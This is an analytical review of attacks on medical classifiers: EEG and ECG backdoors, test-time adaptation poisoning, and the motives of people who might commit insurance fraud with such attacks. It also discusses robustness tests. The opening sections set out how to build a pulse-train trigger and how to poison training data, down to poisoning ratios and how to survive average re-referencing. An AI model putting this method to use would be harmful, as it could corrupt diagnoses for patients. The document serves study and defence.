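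### How a classifier learns a pulse

In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in classifiers for three EEG tasks. The tasks were recognising P300 responses, telling imagined right-hand movement from imagined movement of both feet, and detecting from a user's brain response that a speller had just made a mistake.

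The trigger was a train of pulses. Every 200 milliseconds, the voltage stepped up by a fixed amount for 20 milliseconds and then dropped back, so a one-second trial contained five pulses.

1. The attacker takes some EEG trials, adds the pulses to each, and gives all of them the label they want to force later, whatever the person was really doing.
2. The attacker gets these trials into the developers' training data. An insider who collects or processes the data could do this, and so could someone who publishes a dataset for others to download.
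3. The developers train the classifier as usual. In the poisoned trials the pulses always go with the attacker's label, so training can reduce the loss by making the weights respond to them. The clean trials contain no pulses, so the classifier still has to learn the ordinary EEG patterns.
4. In use, the classifier treats ordinary trials normally. When the attacker adds the pulses to a trial, it returns the attacker's label.

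If D is the clean training set, a₁ to aₘ are the attacker's trials, k is the pulse train and t is the chosen label, the developers unknowingly train on

D together with (a₁ + k, t), …, (aₘ + k, t).

The poisoning ratio is m divided by the number of clean training trials. The attacker computes no gradients and doesn't need to know the clean data or the type of classifier.

In the main tests, the ratio of poisoned to clean trials was about 10%, or roughly 220 to 2,200 in the speller-error task. The poisoned trials came from one person, the clean ones from others, and the test trials from someone in neither group, so the trigger had to work across people. The table gives results for the middle of three pulse sizes. Attack success is the share of pulsed trials from the other class that the classifier gave the attacker's label.

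| Task and classifier | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Attack success, unpoisoned | Attack success, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speller errors, EEGNet | 65.5% | 65.5% | 5.2% | 76.8% |
| Speller errors, classical pipeline | 64.8% | 66.5% | 6.0% | 87.1% |
| Imagined movement, EEGNet | 63.0% | 61.7% | 2.3% | 56.3% |
| Imagined movement, classical pipeline | 54.2% | 50.4% | 0.8% | 20.3% |
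| P300, EEGNet | 66.7% | 66.4% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| P300, classical pipeline | 63.8% | 60.2% | 6.6% | 99.0% |

The pulses did little to a classifier that had never seen them in training, so the attack really does depend on the poisoning. (The unpoisoned success rates are so low that the count presumably included only trials that the classifier got right without the pulses. A classifier with 66% accuracy would otherwise give the attacker's label to many trials by mistake.)

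The classical pipeline for imagined movement had learned almost nothing about the task, so its results aren't good evidence for Meng and colleagues' suggestion that it was more resilient. Guessing would score 50%, since the two movements were equally common, and the pipeline scored 54.2% before poisoning and 50.4% after it.

They also describe the clean accuracies as very close to those of unpoisoned classifiers. If so, a developer who tests only on clean data would not notice the poisoning. The description fits most results, but not the P300 task with the smallest pulses, where EEGNet's clean accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.3% and the attack succeeded only 5.8% of the time. The pulses may have been too faint for the network to use, in which case the poisoned trials were just mislabelled training data that lowered its accuracy.

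The attack often worked with fewer poisoned trials. With EEGNet, poisoning 6% of trials gave an average success rate of 60% on speller errors and imagined movement, and poisoning 1% gave 80% on the P300 task.

### Delivering the trigger to a live signal

The templates in the P300 speller attack had to line up with the flashes. Meng and colleagues removed this requirement by shifting the pulses by a random amount, up to 160 milliseconds, in each poisoned trial. The classifier learned to respond to the pulses wherever they fell, so the attacker no longer needed to know when a trial began. The pulse size didn't have to match the training data exactly either.

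The pulses also survived filtering and downsampling, so an attacker could in principle add them while the device records the EEG. Earlier EEG attacks needed a module between preprocessing and the classifier. Meng and colleagues conclude that their attack is much easier to carry out. This is plausible, but they added the pulses to public recordings in software and left hardware testing for future work.

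Many EEG systems subtract the average of all channels from each channel, which completely removes a trigger pulse that is identical on every channel. The researchers therefore tried adding the pulse to a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the channels. This usually worked well, but for one network on the P300 task the success rate ranged from 57% to 99% depending on how many channels carried the pulse.

Later work changed the poisoning and the trigger. *Active Poisoning* (2024) considers a user who trains a classifier partly on poisoned EEG downloaded from other people, and finds that choosing which trials to poison works better than picking them at random. In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), the trigger is a filter applied to the EEG instead of a pulse added to it.

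### The ECG backdoor

Chang and colleagues included a backdoor experiment in their survey of healthcare AI, using the same 8,528 recordings and the same kind of 13-layer network as Han and colleagues. The attacker could alter part of the training data and the live recordings, for instance through a virus in the storage system, but didn't know the network. The trigger was a cosine wave covering 2% or 5% of a 30-second recording (0.6 or 1.5 seconds). The attacker wanted the network to classify any recording containing the trigger as atrial fibrillation.

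With the shorter trigger and 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack never worked. With 5% poisoned, it worked 97.67% of the time, while accuracy on clean recordings fell from 85.08% to 83.05%. With the longer trigger and 10% poisoned, the success rate was close to 100%. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without the poisoning ratio.

This backdoor causes false alarms. The researchers didn't test a trigger that hides fibrillation, which would probably be more dangerous. Their only evidence that the trigger is hard to see is a plotted example, and they didn't test whether cardiologists could spot it. If the units are the same, the trigger's amplitude of 25 is two and a half times the limit that Han and colleagues set for their attack on the same recordings.

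It isn't clear whether the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, argue from other studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough for an attack to succeed, however large the dataset is. The recent finding they cite for this is about poisoned documents, not physiological signals. The ECG result fits either view, since 1% of the recordings is at most 85 and 5% is at most 426. Separating the two would require keeping the number of poisoned recordings fixed while changing the size of the training set.

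#### When hospitals train together

Chang and colleagues repeated the attack with federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. Each institution trains a copy on its own recordings, and a server averages the results. Their simulation had 100 institutions, 20 of which took part in each round.

When 30% of the institutions were malicious and poisoned 40% of their data, the trigger worked 65.4% of the time. If every institution held the same amount of data, 12% of all recordings were poisoned, yet the trigger worked much less often than when 5% of a single dataset was poisoned. Averaging with honest institutions' models may have weakened the backdoor.

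The damage to clean accuracy was also easier to notice in most of the nine settings Chang and colleagues tried. Accuracy was 70.2% without poisoning. With poisoning, it fell in seven settings, by almost ten percentage points in the worst case, and was slightly higher in the other two. The attack's success rate rose consistently with the share of poisoned data, but not with the share of malicious institutions, although Chang and colleagues write that it rose consistently with both. With 10% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 22.8% when 20% of institutions were malicious, 24.2% at 30%, and 17.0% at 50%.

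### Whether a backdoor needs control of both kinds of data

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. This description fits the EEG and ECG experiments but is too narrow for backdoors in general, because an attacker can also plant one through the model or its source code.

Chang and colleagues list "model control" as a separate capability, and one of their examples is embedding a trigger in the model's parameters. An employee of a software supplier might do this by altering the weights of a finished ECG model, without touching the training data. The attacker would still have to get the trigger into a live recording. The NIST taxonomy can accommodate this case, since its index lists "backdoor poisoning" and "model poisoning" separately and also places model poisoning under supply-chain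 attacks. The statement is therefore best read as applying to backdoor poisoning.

An attacker who can change source code has at least two more routes. A changed training program could add the trigger to some recordings as it loads them, leaving the stored dataset clean. A changed diagnostic program could include a line that returns "normal" whenever a certain pattern appears, without any learning. This is an ordinary software backdoor, and it would leave no trace in the model's weights. Hardware can contain backdoors too. Bagley and colleagues mention a widely used contactless access card with a secret mechanism in its circuits that let anyone who knew of it bypass the card's protections within minutes.

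Some attacks called backdoors also do not require control of the live input. In a hypothetical scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to the million that a hospital regularly uses to retrain its pneumonia detector. The detector then misses pneumonia in patients from a particular demographic group. Abtahi and colleagues call this a backdoor, but nobody has to alter a live scan because the patients already have the feature that triggers it. "Targeted poisoning" is a clearer name when the attacker never supplies the trigger.

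### Models that adapt to their inputs

A classifier often does worse when its inputs differ from its training data, for example because a hospital has bought a different scanner. Test-time adaptation tries to correct this during use by adjusting the model to the inputs it receives, without using their correct labels.

One method adjusts the normalisation inside the network. Many networks contain layers that take an internal value z, subtract an average μ and divide by a standard deviation σ:

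(z − μ) / σ.

In a frozen model, the mean μ and standard deviation σ used for normalization come from the training data. An adapting model can recalculate them from a batch of current inputs, which makes each prediction depend on the other inputs in the batch.

Suppose that ten patients' recordings have an average value of 1.0 at one such layer, and that the network reports fibrillation when a patient's value is above the average. One patient's value is 1.5, so the network reports fibrillation. An attacker then alters another of the ten recordings so that its value rises from 1 to 11. The average rises to 2.0, and the network no longer reports fibrillation for the first patient, even though that patient's recording is unchanged.

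Another method also updates some of the model's weights. With no correct labels available, the model needs a different quantity to improve, and a common choice is the entropy of its own predictions,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gives to each label. A model that is torn between two labels at 50% each has an entropy of 0.69, while one that is 99% sure has an entropy of 0.06. Each update makes the model a little more confident, on the assumption that its best guesses are mostly right. The new weights then carry over to the next inputs. An altered input that pushes the weights in a bad direction can therefore affect people whose recordings arrive later.

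### Changing the label of an unaltered image

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this on photographs with computer-generated blur, fog or noise. Their attacker tries to make the model give a chosen wrong label to one particular image submitted by someone else. The attacker knows the model's weights and can see the other images in the batch, but can only add images of their own.

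On the largest set of photographs, 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against all six adaptation methods. On a smaller, simpler set, 10 images succeeded 23% to 26% of the time, and the attack needed 40 to pass 80%. The malicious images could look like anything in these tests. When the researchers limited the change to 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, which is nearly invisible, 32 images still succeeded close to 100% of the time on the largest set.

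A partial defence is to mix the batch's average with the one from training, which the attacker can't influence. In the example above, giving the training average of 1.0 a weight of 0.6 and the manipulated average of 2.0 a weight of 0.4 produces 1.4. The patient's 1.5 is still above this, so the label doesn't change. In the experiments, combining this mixture with an adversarially trained network reduced the attack's success rate with 20 malicious images to about 20%. More malicious images could still overcome the defence.

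### Test-time poisoning

The attacker in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) is weaker and has the broader aim of making the model worse for all users. The attacker can submit images but cannot see the model's weights or outputs. They know which adaptation method the model uses and can collect data similar to its training set.

In their most striking result, ten poisoned images cut a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The paper's introduction attributes this drop to a method that retrains part of the network on a side task, but the detailed results attribute it to a simpler method that only updates the normalisation. The attack on that simpler method used ordinary photographs with random noise added. Random noise rarely fools a frozen classifier, but here it only has to distort an average used in the normalisation.

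The update rule explains why so few images were enough. After each image, the model calculates

new average = (1 − m) · old average + m · current average,

and m starts at about 0.1 and shrinks towards 0.005. With the settings that Cong and colleagues used, the first ten images together supply more than half of the resulting average. Once m has shrunk, ten images would supply only about 5%. The 76.20% to 41.83% drop therefore describes an attack on a newly deployed model, and the same ten images should do far less to one that has already adapted to hundreds of others.

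Mixing poisoned images with genuine ones also weakened the attack. For one method, poisoning a fifth of the batches lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the test images.

The damage outlasted the poisoned images but was temporary. Cong and colleagues fed the normalisation-based model either 50 or 500 poisoned images and then 500 clean ones. Its accuracy on blurred photographs recovered to about 66% in both cases, which they regard as normal. When the clean images came first and 500 poisoned ones followed, accuracy ended at 44.43%. They accept that recovery is inevitable with enough clean inputs, but point out that a temporary failure can cause an accident.

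Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, think that both earlier studies made things too easy for the attacker. A cloud service changes its weights with every update, so an outsider is unlikely to know the current ones, and it doesn't normally show one customer another's inputs. Nor can an attacker usually submit all the poison before anyone else uses the service. (This last objection applies to the main results from Cong and colleagues, but they did also test mixed and later arrivals.)

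Su and colleagues distinguish damage to the current batch from damage to what the model learns. An attacker who can see the other images in a batch may only be distorting their shared average, which has little to do with corrupting the model for later users.

Under stricter rules, the paper found that adapting models were "more robust than previously believed", but also that its own attack beat the earlier ones. The attack builds an imitation of the model from its public initial weights and keeps it up to date using the model's answers to the attacker's queries. I read the paper more as a correction to how large the risk looked in 2023 than as reassurance.

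### Adaptation in EEG, and triggers without a training set

These attacks used photographs, but models for biomedical signals also adapt during use. *Online Adaptation via Dual-Stage Alignment and Self-Supervision for Fast-Calibration Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) compares methods of adapting an EEG decoder to a new user. Its own method raised average accuracy by 6.14% with one network and 3.38% with another. The entropy method raised it by 2.51% with the first network but lowered it by 2.67% with the second, so adaptation can reduce accuracy even without an attack.

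One method in that comparison can update after every trial or after every eight. In a batch of eight, a single altered trial makes up 12.5% of the data, a larger share than the 5% that Wu and colleagues needed on their largest set. Their success rate cannot be assumed to hold for EEG, though. The victim would also be different, because a brain-computer interface usually serves one person, and an altered trial would mostly affect that person's later commands. A cloud service that adapts to ECGs from many patients would be closer to the photograph experiments.

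Adaptation can also let an attacker create a backdoor without access to the original training data. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, observed that earlier targeted attacks pulled similar benign images towards the same wrong label, which made that label suspiciously common. In their attack on photographs, the adapting model misclassifies only images that carry the attacker's trigger and classifies the others almost normally. The attacker supplies only live inputs, but the model trains on some of them. The NIST statement again fits only if "training data" includes whatever a deployed model learns from.

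That wider meaning also makes "poisoning" the right word for these attacks. NIST ties data poisoning to the training stage, and a model that updates itself in use is still being trained. If a frozen model receives the same altered input, its parameters don't change, so the next patient's result is unaffected. Calling that "poisoning" would suggest lasting damage and might lead a hospital to replace an undamaged model.

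### Three questions for naming an attack

Three questions separate most of these cases. "Learned parameters" here means the weights and any normalisation averages that the model keeps.

1. Did the attacker cause a change in the model's learned parameters?
2. Did the attacker change a live input?
3. Does the effect of that live change outlast the input?

| Example | Parameters changed? | Live input changed? | Effect outlasts it? | Name |
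|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth change to a stored ECG, read by a frozen classifier | No | Yes | No | Evasion attack |
| Mislabelled scans in a hospital's retraining data | Yes | No | Does not arise | Data poisoning |
| EEG pulses that a classifier learned from poisoned trials | Yes | Yes | No | Backdoor attack |
| Noisy images sent to a classifier that keeps its updated averages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test-time poisoning |
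| Malicious images in a batch whose averages the classifier then discards | No | Yes | Not beyond the batch | Evasion through other inputs |

The EEG backdoor gets a "no" in the fourth column because the classifier gives the next trial without pulses its normal label. The classifier keeps its planted response to the pulses, but that response came from the training data, not the live change.

The last example is hard to classify. One of the six methods that Wu and colleagues attacked recalculates its averages for each batch and carries nothing forward, so "poisoning" is the wrong word. But the attack can cause a wrong result for someone who submitted an unaltered image, which an ordinary evasion attack can't do. Anyone reporting such an attack should state whose input the attacker changed and whose was misclassified.

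The questions also work only if the program around the model is intact. If it contained a hidden line of code that returns "normal" whenever it finds a certain pattern, the answers to the questions would be the same as for an evasion attack, and only inspecting the software would distinguish the two.

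## Who would alter a medical input, and what has been observed

In most of the studies described so far, researchers assumed an attacker with a goal and some access, then measured how much damage the attacker could do. They wrote less about who the attacker might be, or whether anyone has tampered with the inputs of a medical classifier in clinical use.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argued that American health insurance already supplies a motive. A doctor can earn more if a classifier reports a disease that justifies treatment, and an insurer saves money if it doesn't. The argument rests on four premises:

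1. Payment depends on the diagnosis.
2. Some of the people who supply medical data will distort it for money.
3. Insurers let a classifier's reading of an image or trace decide whether they pay.
4. Someone can change that reading without an auditor noticing.

### Money, codes and images

The evidence for the first two premises is strong. American doctors bill insurers with codes for a patient's conditions and treatment, and those codes determine the payment. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues say that "upcoding", which means billing for a related but more expensive service than the one performed, is rampant. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, an earlier preprint by Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Chang and colleagues mention a more recent case in which the US Department of Justice charged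 193 people, 76 of them doctors or other medical professionals, with fraud involving $1.6 billion in losses.

Some of this behaviour isn't clearly fraud. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. It suggested billing for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every submitted code is accurate, but leaving one out changes the insurer's decision. If a trained model reads the codes, this is test-time input manipulation, even though it doesn't require computing a gradient.

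But this evidence concerns billing codes. A doctor can defend a generous code as a matter of judgement, but adding computed noise to a photograph would be overt fraud, as Finlayson and colleagues accept. Doctors' willingness to choose generous codes is therefore only weak evidence that they would be willing to alter photographs in this way.

The third premise was a forecast. In 2019, insurers used automated fraud detectors on billing codes, and many were beginning to ask for images and text as proof. In the main example in the *Science* paper, which is hypothetical, an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma classifier approves. The preprint called this kind of algorithmic confirmation "seemingly inevitable". Until an insurer adopts it, a doctor can gain at least as much by writing down a different diagnosis as by fooling the classifier.

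### How easily the reading changes

The 2018 preprint reports an experiment on the fourth premise. Finlayson and colleagues trained three classifiers of a standard type to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They then altered the images, either with changes too small to see or with visible patches. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

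| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small change, computed on the network itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small change, computed on a similar network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch computed on the network itself | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch computed on a similar network | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image of the wanted class | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

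The preprint calls the attacks computed on a similar network "black-box", but "gray-box" is more accurate because the attacker knew the architecture. An attacker could plausibly know this, since most medical image classifiers at the time were adapted from a few standard networks. The claim that nobody could see the small changes is the researchers' own judgement, and they report no test with doctors.

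A classifier's reading is easy to change, but whether the changed image would get past an auditor is harder to assess. A fraudulent dermatologist could send in a photograph of someone else's melanoma, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that an insurer could catch this. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones and search for images that someone has submitted before. A small computed change would pass both checks, since the image still shows the right patient. In their *Science* paper, they predict that fraudsters will start with swapped images and move on to invisible changes once insurers learn to catch the swaps.

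Checking the patient's identity wouldn't stop a dermatologist from photographing a different mole on the same patient or turning the camera. Finlayson and colleagues point out that rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to fool a classifier, and that a dermatologist could in theory hold the camera at any angle. Turning the camera would leave no edited file to find.

A fraudster could also alter only borderline images. Specialists often disagree about these, so an auditor who looks at one can't show that the classifier got it wrong. (If no expert can settle the correct label, nobody can establish that the altered image is an adversarial example either. The fraud works regardless.)

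The argument that insurers would alter images is weaker. In the preprint's scenario, official rules oblige an insurer to cover eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic eye disease, and the insurer adds noise to mildly positive images so that the classifier doesn't confirm it. The insurer would need access to the images before the classifier processes them. The patient's doctor would presumably still have the original image and could rerun the classifier on it.

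Greed is not the only motive. A doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid might add phrases to the record that lower an insurer's automated risk score. A company testing a drug might alter the scans taken after treatment if regulators let an algorithm judge the result.

### Five kinds of attacker

Chang and colleagues' survey groups potential attackers on healthcare AI by who they are. The last column of the table lists the attack the survey assigns to each attacker or, where it assigns none, an attack inferred from that person's access.

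| Attacker | Possible motive | Knowledge and access | Attacks within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Hide a stigmatised condition, or move up a surgery waiting list | Generally no access to the model, but can alter data sent from home | Evasion, probably by crude means |
| Healthcare practitioner | Bill for unnecessary or fictitious treatment | Usually black-box; can alter inputs and see the outputs | Evasion guided by queries |
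| Model provider | Learn private information | Up to white-box; may control the training data or the model | Model poisoning, privacy attacks |
| Outside organisation, such as an insurer | Save or earn money | Little of either | Evasion or poisoning with an insider's help |
| Cybercriminal | Disrupt a service or steal data | Gray-box or black-box, through a security flaw or a deceived employee | Evasion, data poisoning, backdoors, shutting the system down |

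The survey doesn't apply these categories consistently. It describes model providers as "honest-but-curious", meaning that they run the model correctly but may look at data they shouldn't, yet it also names them as the usual source of model poisoning, which an honest provider would not carry out. Cybercriminals typically lack direct control of the training data, but the survey assigns them the attacks that require such control. They could gain it with malware, so the table shows what each attacker might reach but gives little information about how likely that is.

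Insurers and similar organisations may have the most money at stake, according to Chang and colleagues, but they have among the least access, so they would need a partner. An insurer is unlikely to find one in a doctor, because doctors usually want the opposite result. The model provider seems a more natural choice.

The ECG attacks by Han and colleagues and in ECGadv needed the network's weights. Of the people in the table, only the model provider routinely has these, and the provider could change the model or its output directly without altering the patient's recording. The label-only search by Lam and colleagues suits a practitioner much better, but it took more than 31,000 queries for each recording. A practitioner might avoid these queries by computing the change on a similar network, but the attack would succeed less often.

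### The objection that there are easier ways

Gilmer and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the whole field in 2018. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to use a change that no human could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. In the examples usually given, the attacker had better options. Papers on self-driving cars described subtle alterations to a stop sign, but knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Others described altering a bank cheque so that a neural network would read a larger amount, but ordinary cheque fraud already exists, and a forgery that also convinces the bank teller is more useful than one that only the machine misreads.

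They also described what they called the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier will make a mistake. This can work as medical fraud. The melanoma classifier in the preprint mislabelled 12.4% of unaltered images. If its errors were spread evenly over benign and malignant moles, a dermatologist who submitted images of 100 benign moles would get about 12 approved for removal without altering any of the images. Many defences against small changes make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, which would help this dermatologist.

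Resistance to small changes does not carry over to cruder ones either. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network for handwritten digits to resist small perturbations, and it was still the best of its kind in 2018. Gilmer and colleagues drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit easy to read, and typically needed six tries to produce an error.

Image generators have since made it easier to falsify a medical input. *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, in The Straits Times, describes a study in which 17 radiologists read 264 X-rays, half of them generated by ChatGPT or a specialised image generator. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed anything artificial before the researchers told them. After that, they could tell real images from fakes 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study's leader named fraudulent lawsuits as one danger,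 for instance over a fracture that never happened. Someone submitting such an image needs neither the classifier's weights nor a real scan, though an insurer might still catch the fake by comparing it with earlier images.

### What a small change is good for

One reply is that a small change leaves the record looking genuine, with the right patient, the right date and anatomy that matches earlier visits, so a person who opens the file sees nothing odd. Gilmer and colleagues agree that changes that are harder to see may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. But they dispute that an attacker needs the change to be invisible, since one who can't manage that can make a larger change or start from a different image.

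The insurance case supports their argument, I think even more strongly than they claimed. An insurer's auditor normally sees only the submitted image, so it has to look like a genuine image of this patient but doesn't have to match the original. If the auditor does have the original, software can find any difference between the two files, however small. Finlayson and colleagues propose a similar check, in which the system computes a hash (a "fingerprint" of the image data) at the moment of capture and stores it. Changing one pixel afterwards gives a different hash. A strict limit on how visible the changes are therefore matters mostly when people compare images by eye and nobody compares the files.

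Like a scanner's digital signature, a hash is valid for whatever the device recorded, so it would not reveal tampering before the recording. Finlayson and colleagues describe an example in which an eye doctor sticks a computed patch on the camera lens.

A second reply is that worst-case tests are informative whoever the attacker is. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, made a version of this argument in a section where he disagrees with his co-authors. Ordinary test error measures how often a classifier fails on typical inputs, but an attacker cares more about whether a failure is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Errors such as FGSM examples can be extremely rare among all possible inputs, yet an attacker can still produce them on demand.

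Goodfellow's answer to the loss of accuracy is to ask how often an attacker will be present. Suppose that a share q of inputs come from an attacker, and that a defence costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs while gaining g points on attacked ones. The defence reduces the total number of errors if

q · g > (1 − q) · c, or equivalently q > c / (c + g).

In the comparison of image classifiers that the paper reproduces, the better of two defences was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. If a hospital's defence lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points on unaltered scans and raised it by 60 on altered ones, the threshold would be 2/62, or about 3.2%. In a department that reads 200 scans a day, more than six would have to be altered every day to justify the defence.

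That calculation treats all errors as equal, but one deliberately hidden heart attack may matter more than several false alarms. The 2018 preprint describes this as an ethical trade-off and recommends that developers state it in numbers. Still, the calculation shows why the frequency of real adversarial attacks matters even to people who only want an accurate classifier, and why failure under PGD doesn't by itself determine what a hospital should buy.

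### Evasion outside the laboratory

Vassilev and colleagues give real-world examples of evasion from three fields: face recognition, phishing detection and malware detection. None is medical.

The face-recognition cases support the insurance argument's claim about motive. The people who tried to fool ID.me's face checks in 2020 wanted unemployment benefits they weren't entitled to. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. When people had to pass an automated check to get money, some altered its input, mostly by crude means.

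The phishing pages, which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred without optimisation, are the best evidence that real attackers prefer simple methods. However, the researchers examined only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. A well-optimised attack would ideally make the detector confident that the page was harmless, which would have kept the page out of the sample.

The malware examples are different because they come from researchers, who got past several commercial products, in one case by training their own copy of an email filter and studying it for weaknesses. The NIST taxonomy describes these as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild. They show that deployed products can be vulnerable to more sophisticated methods, but not whether criminals use them.

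### Reports from medicine

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. A limited web and news search in October 2026 found no confirmed case since then of anyone altering an input to fool a medical classifier in clinical use.

The search did find one claim, in AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, that an attacker added the same invisible pattern to several hundred chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the east of England so that screening software would miss disease. The page is dated May 2026 and calls the incident confirmed. It names no author, trust or software vendor, and the search found no statement from the trust or from any of the three public bodies listed as notified. The details also fit together poorly. The pattern was supposedly designed to produce confident negative results, but the vendor reportedly noticed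 it because scores drifted towards the middle of the range. The claim is too poorly supported to cite as a real attack unless someone identifiable confirms it.

Some other items that look like incidents are research. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, includes Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), which covers a laboratory test in which researchers manipulated medical chatbots into giving unsafe advice. This is a reason to read the entries in such a database before counting them. Similarly, Karolinska Institutet (2026) asked researchers about their poisoning scenario, in which coordinated patients feed scripted histories into medical records that later become training data. The researchers said the scenario was hypothetical and that they weren't suggesting it was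 happening.

Hospitals demonstrably face cruder attacks than input manipulation. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports on a meeting where people who wrote new American security guidelines described radiology departments as particularly vulnerable to cyberattack, with ransomware the main threat. Ransomware locks files or systems until the victim pays, so the criminal does not need a classifier to produce a wrong label. Researchers have different priorities. Of the studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 43.8% concerned adversarial examples for evasion and 8.2% concerned attacks on a model's availability.

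The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened. A successful attack would look like an ordinary software error, and an investigator would find many such errors in a classifier that is wrong about one image in eight. The hospital archives that Mirsky and colleagues knew of in their CT study didn't use digital signatures, so an altered file would have carried no mark of the change. Hospitals may also not disclose the attacks they find. A campaign against many hospitals would probably have been discovered by now, but a single doctor who altered a few borderline images a month could easily have gone unnoticed.

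## Noise tests, attack tests and certificates

Nobody has confirmed an attack on a medical classifier in clinical use, so the evidence about how robust these classifiers are comes from tests and proofs. A noise test adds disturbances that no attacker chose, such as sensor noise or a lost electrode, and measures how performance changes. An attack test searches for the most damaging change within a budget. The share of inputs that the classifier still gets right, called its robust accuracy, is an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attacker, because a better search might find changes that this one missed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance can alter the label, so it gives a lower limit.

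### One seizure detector, three families of change

*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) describes open-source software that alters EEG recordings in controlled ways and measures how well a seizure detector still works on them. Changes in the environment family imitate differences in equipment, such as different filters, coarser digitisation, poor electrode contact and lost channels. Those in the noise family add white noise (random values with equal power at all frequencies), mains hum or sudden spikes, or apply a badly chosen filter. The adversarial family consists of FGSM and PGD.

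The software applies most changes at several strengths, which gives a severity curve, a graph of performance against the size of the disturbance. A detector may perform well up to a certain noise level and then fail quickly, which a test at one strength could miss.

Mohammadi and Zarei tried the software on one published detector and a hospital dataset with about 340 seizures. The table gives some of their results.

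| Change to the recording | Seizures detected | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 16.7 |
| White noise, 20 dB | 56% | 14.7 |
| White noise, 5 dB | 44% | 6.2 |
| White noise, 0 dB (as strong as the signal) | 36% | 1.5 |
| Mains hum, strongest setting | 59% | 12.8 |
| Two electrodes lost | 0% | 0 |
| PGD towards "no seizure", smallest budget | 98% | 247 |
| PGD towards "seizure", smallest budget | 49% | 21.6 |
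| PGD towards "seizure", largest budget | 39% | 8.7 |

Strong white noise reduced the number of seizures the detector found from 195 to 121, but it also eliminated almost all false alarms. The F1 score, which combines the share of seizures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, fell only from 0.62 to 0.52. Someone who looked only at that score could overlook that the detector was now missing nearly two thirds of seizures.

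To see how firm the network's decisions were, the researchers also ran it five times on each recording in a smaller set, randomly switching off different parts each time. In the stretches of seizure that the detector missed, on average fewer than 5% of the votes were for "seizure", whatever the level of white noise. A rule that sends uncertain recordings to a specialist would therefore have caught few of these missed seizures.

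The adversarial results don't match their labels. PGD towards "no seizure" should have made the detector miss seizures, but it found nearly all of them and raised a false alarm about every six minutes. PGD towards "seizure" made it find fewer seizures. A reversed sign in the software would explain the PGD results, but not the FGSM results, where false alarms rose in both directions. Small changes disturb this detector, but it is unclear whether an attacker could choose the direction of the errors.

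The PGD severity curve is also hard to interpret. The search took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each input value by at most 0.1 from its starting point, although the budgets went up to 1.0. If it started from a random point within the budget, as PGD often does, the largest budgets mostly added random noise. That would fit the last row of the table, where the detector missed more seizures and raised fewer false alarms, as it did under white noise.

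Some environment results are too regular to take at face value. All four filters and all 15 kinds of poor electrode contact left the results identical to those from the unaltered recordings, down to the average timing of detections. Yet in the smaller set, two of those filters roughly quadrupled the share of votes for "seizure". This is hard to explain unless the filters were never applied to the detector's input in the full run. Similarly, losing two electrodes apparently stopped all detections in the full run but hardly changed the votes in the smaller set. One test could hardly have affected the detector, because it re-referenced each channel to the average of all the channels, and the stored recordings already had that reference.

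Mohammadi and Zarei argue that their simulated changes make it unnecessary to test a detector on recordings from another hospital. This assumes that someone has thought of every difference that matters, but real recordings from elsewhere would include differences that nobody simulated.

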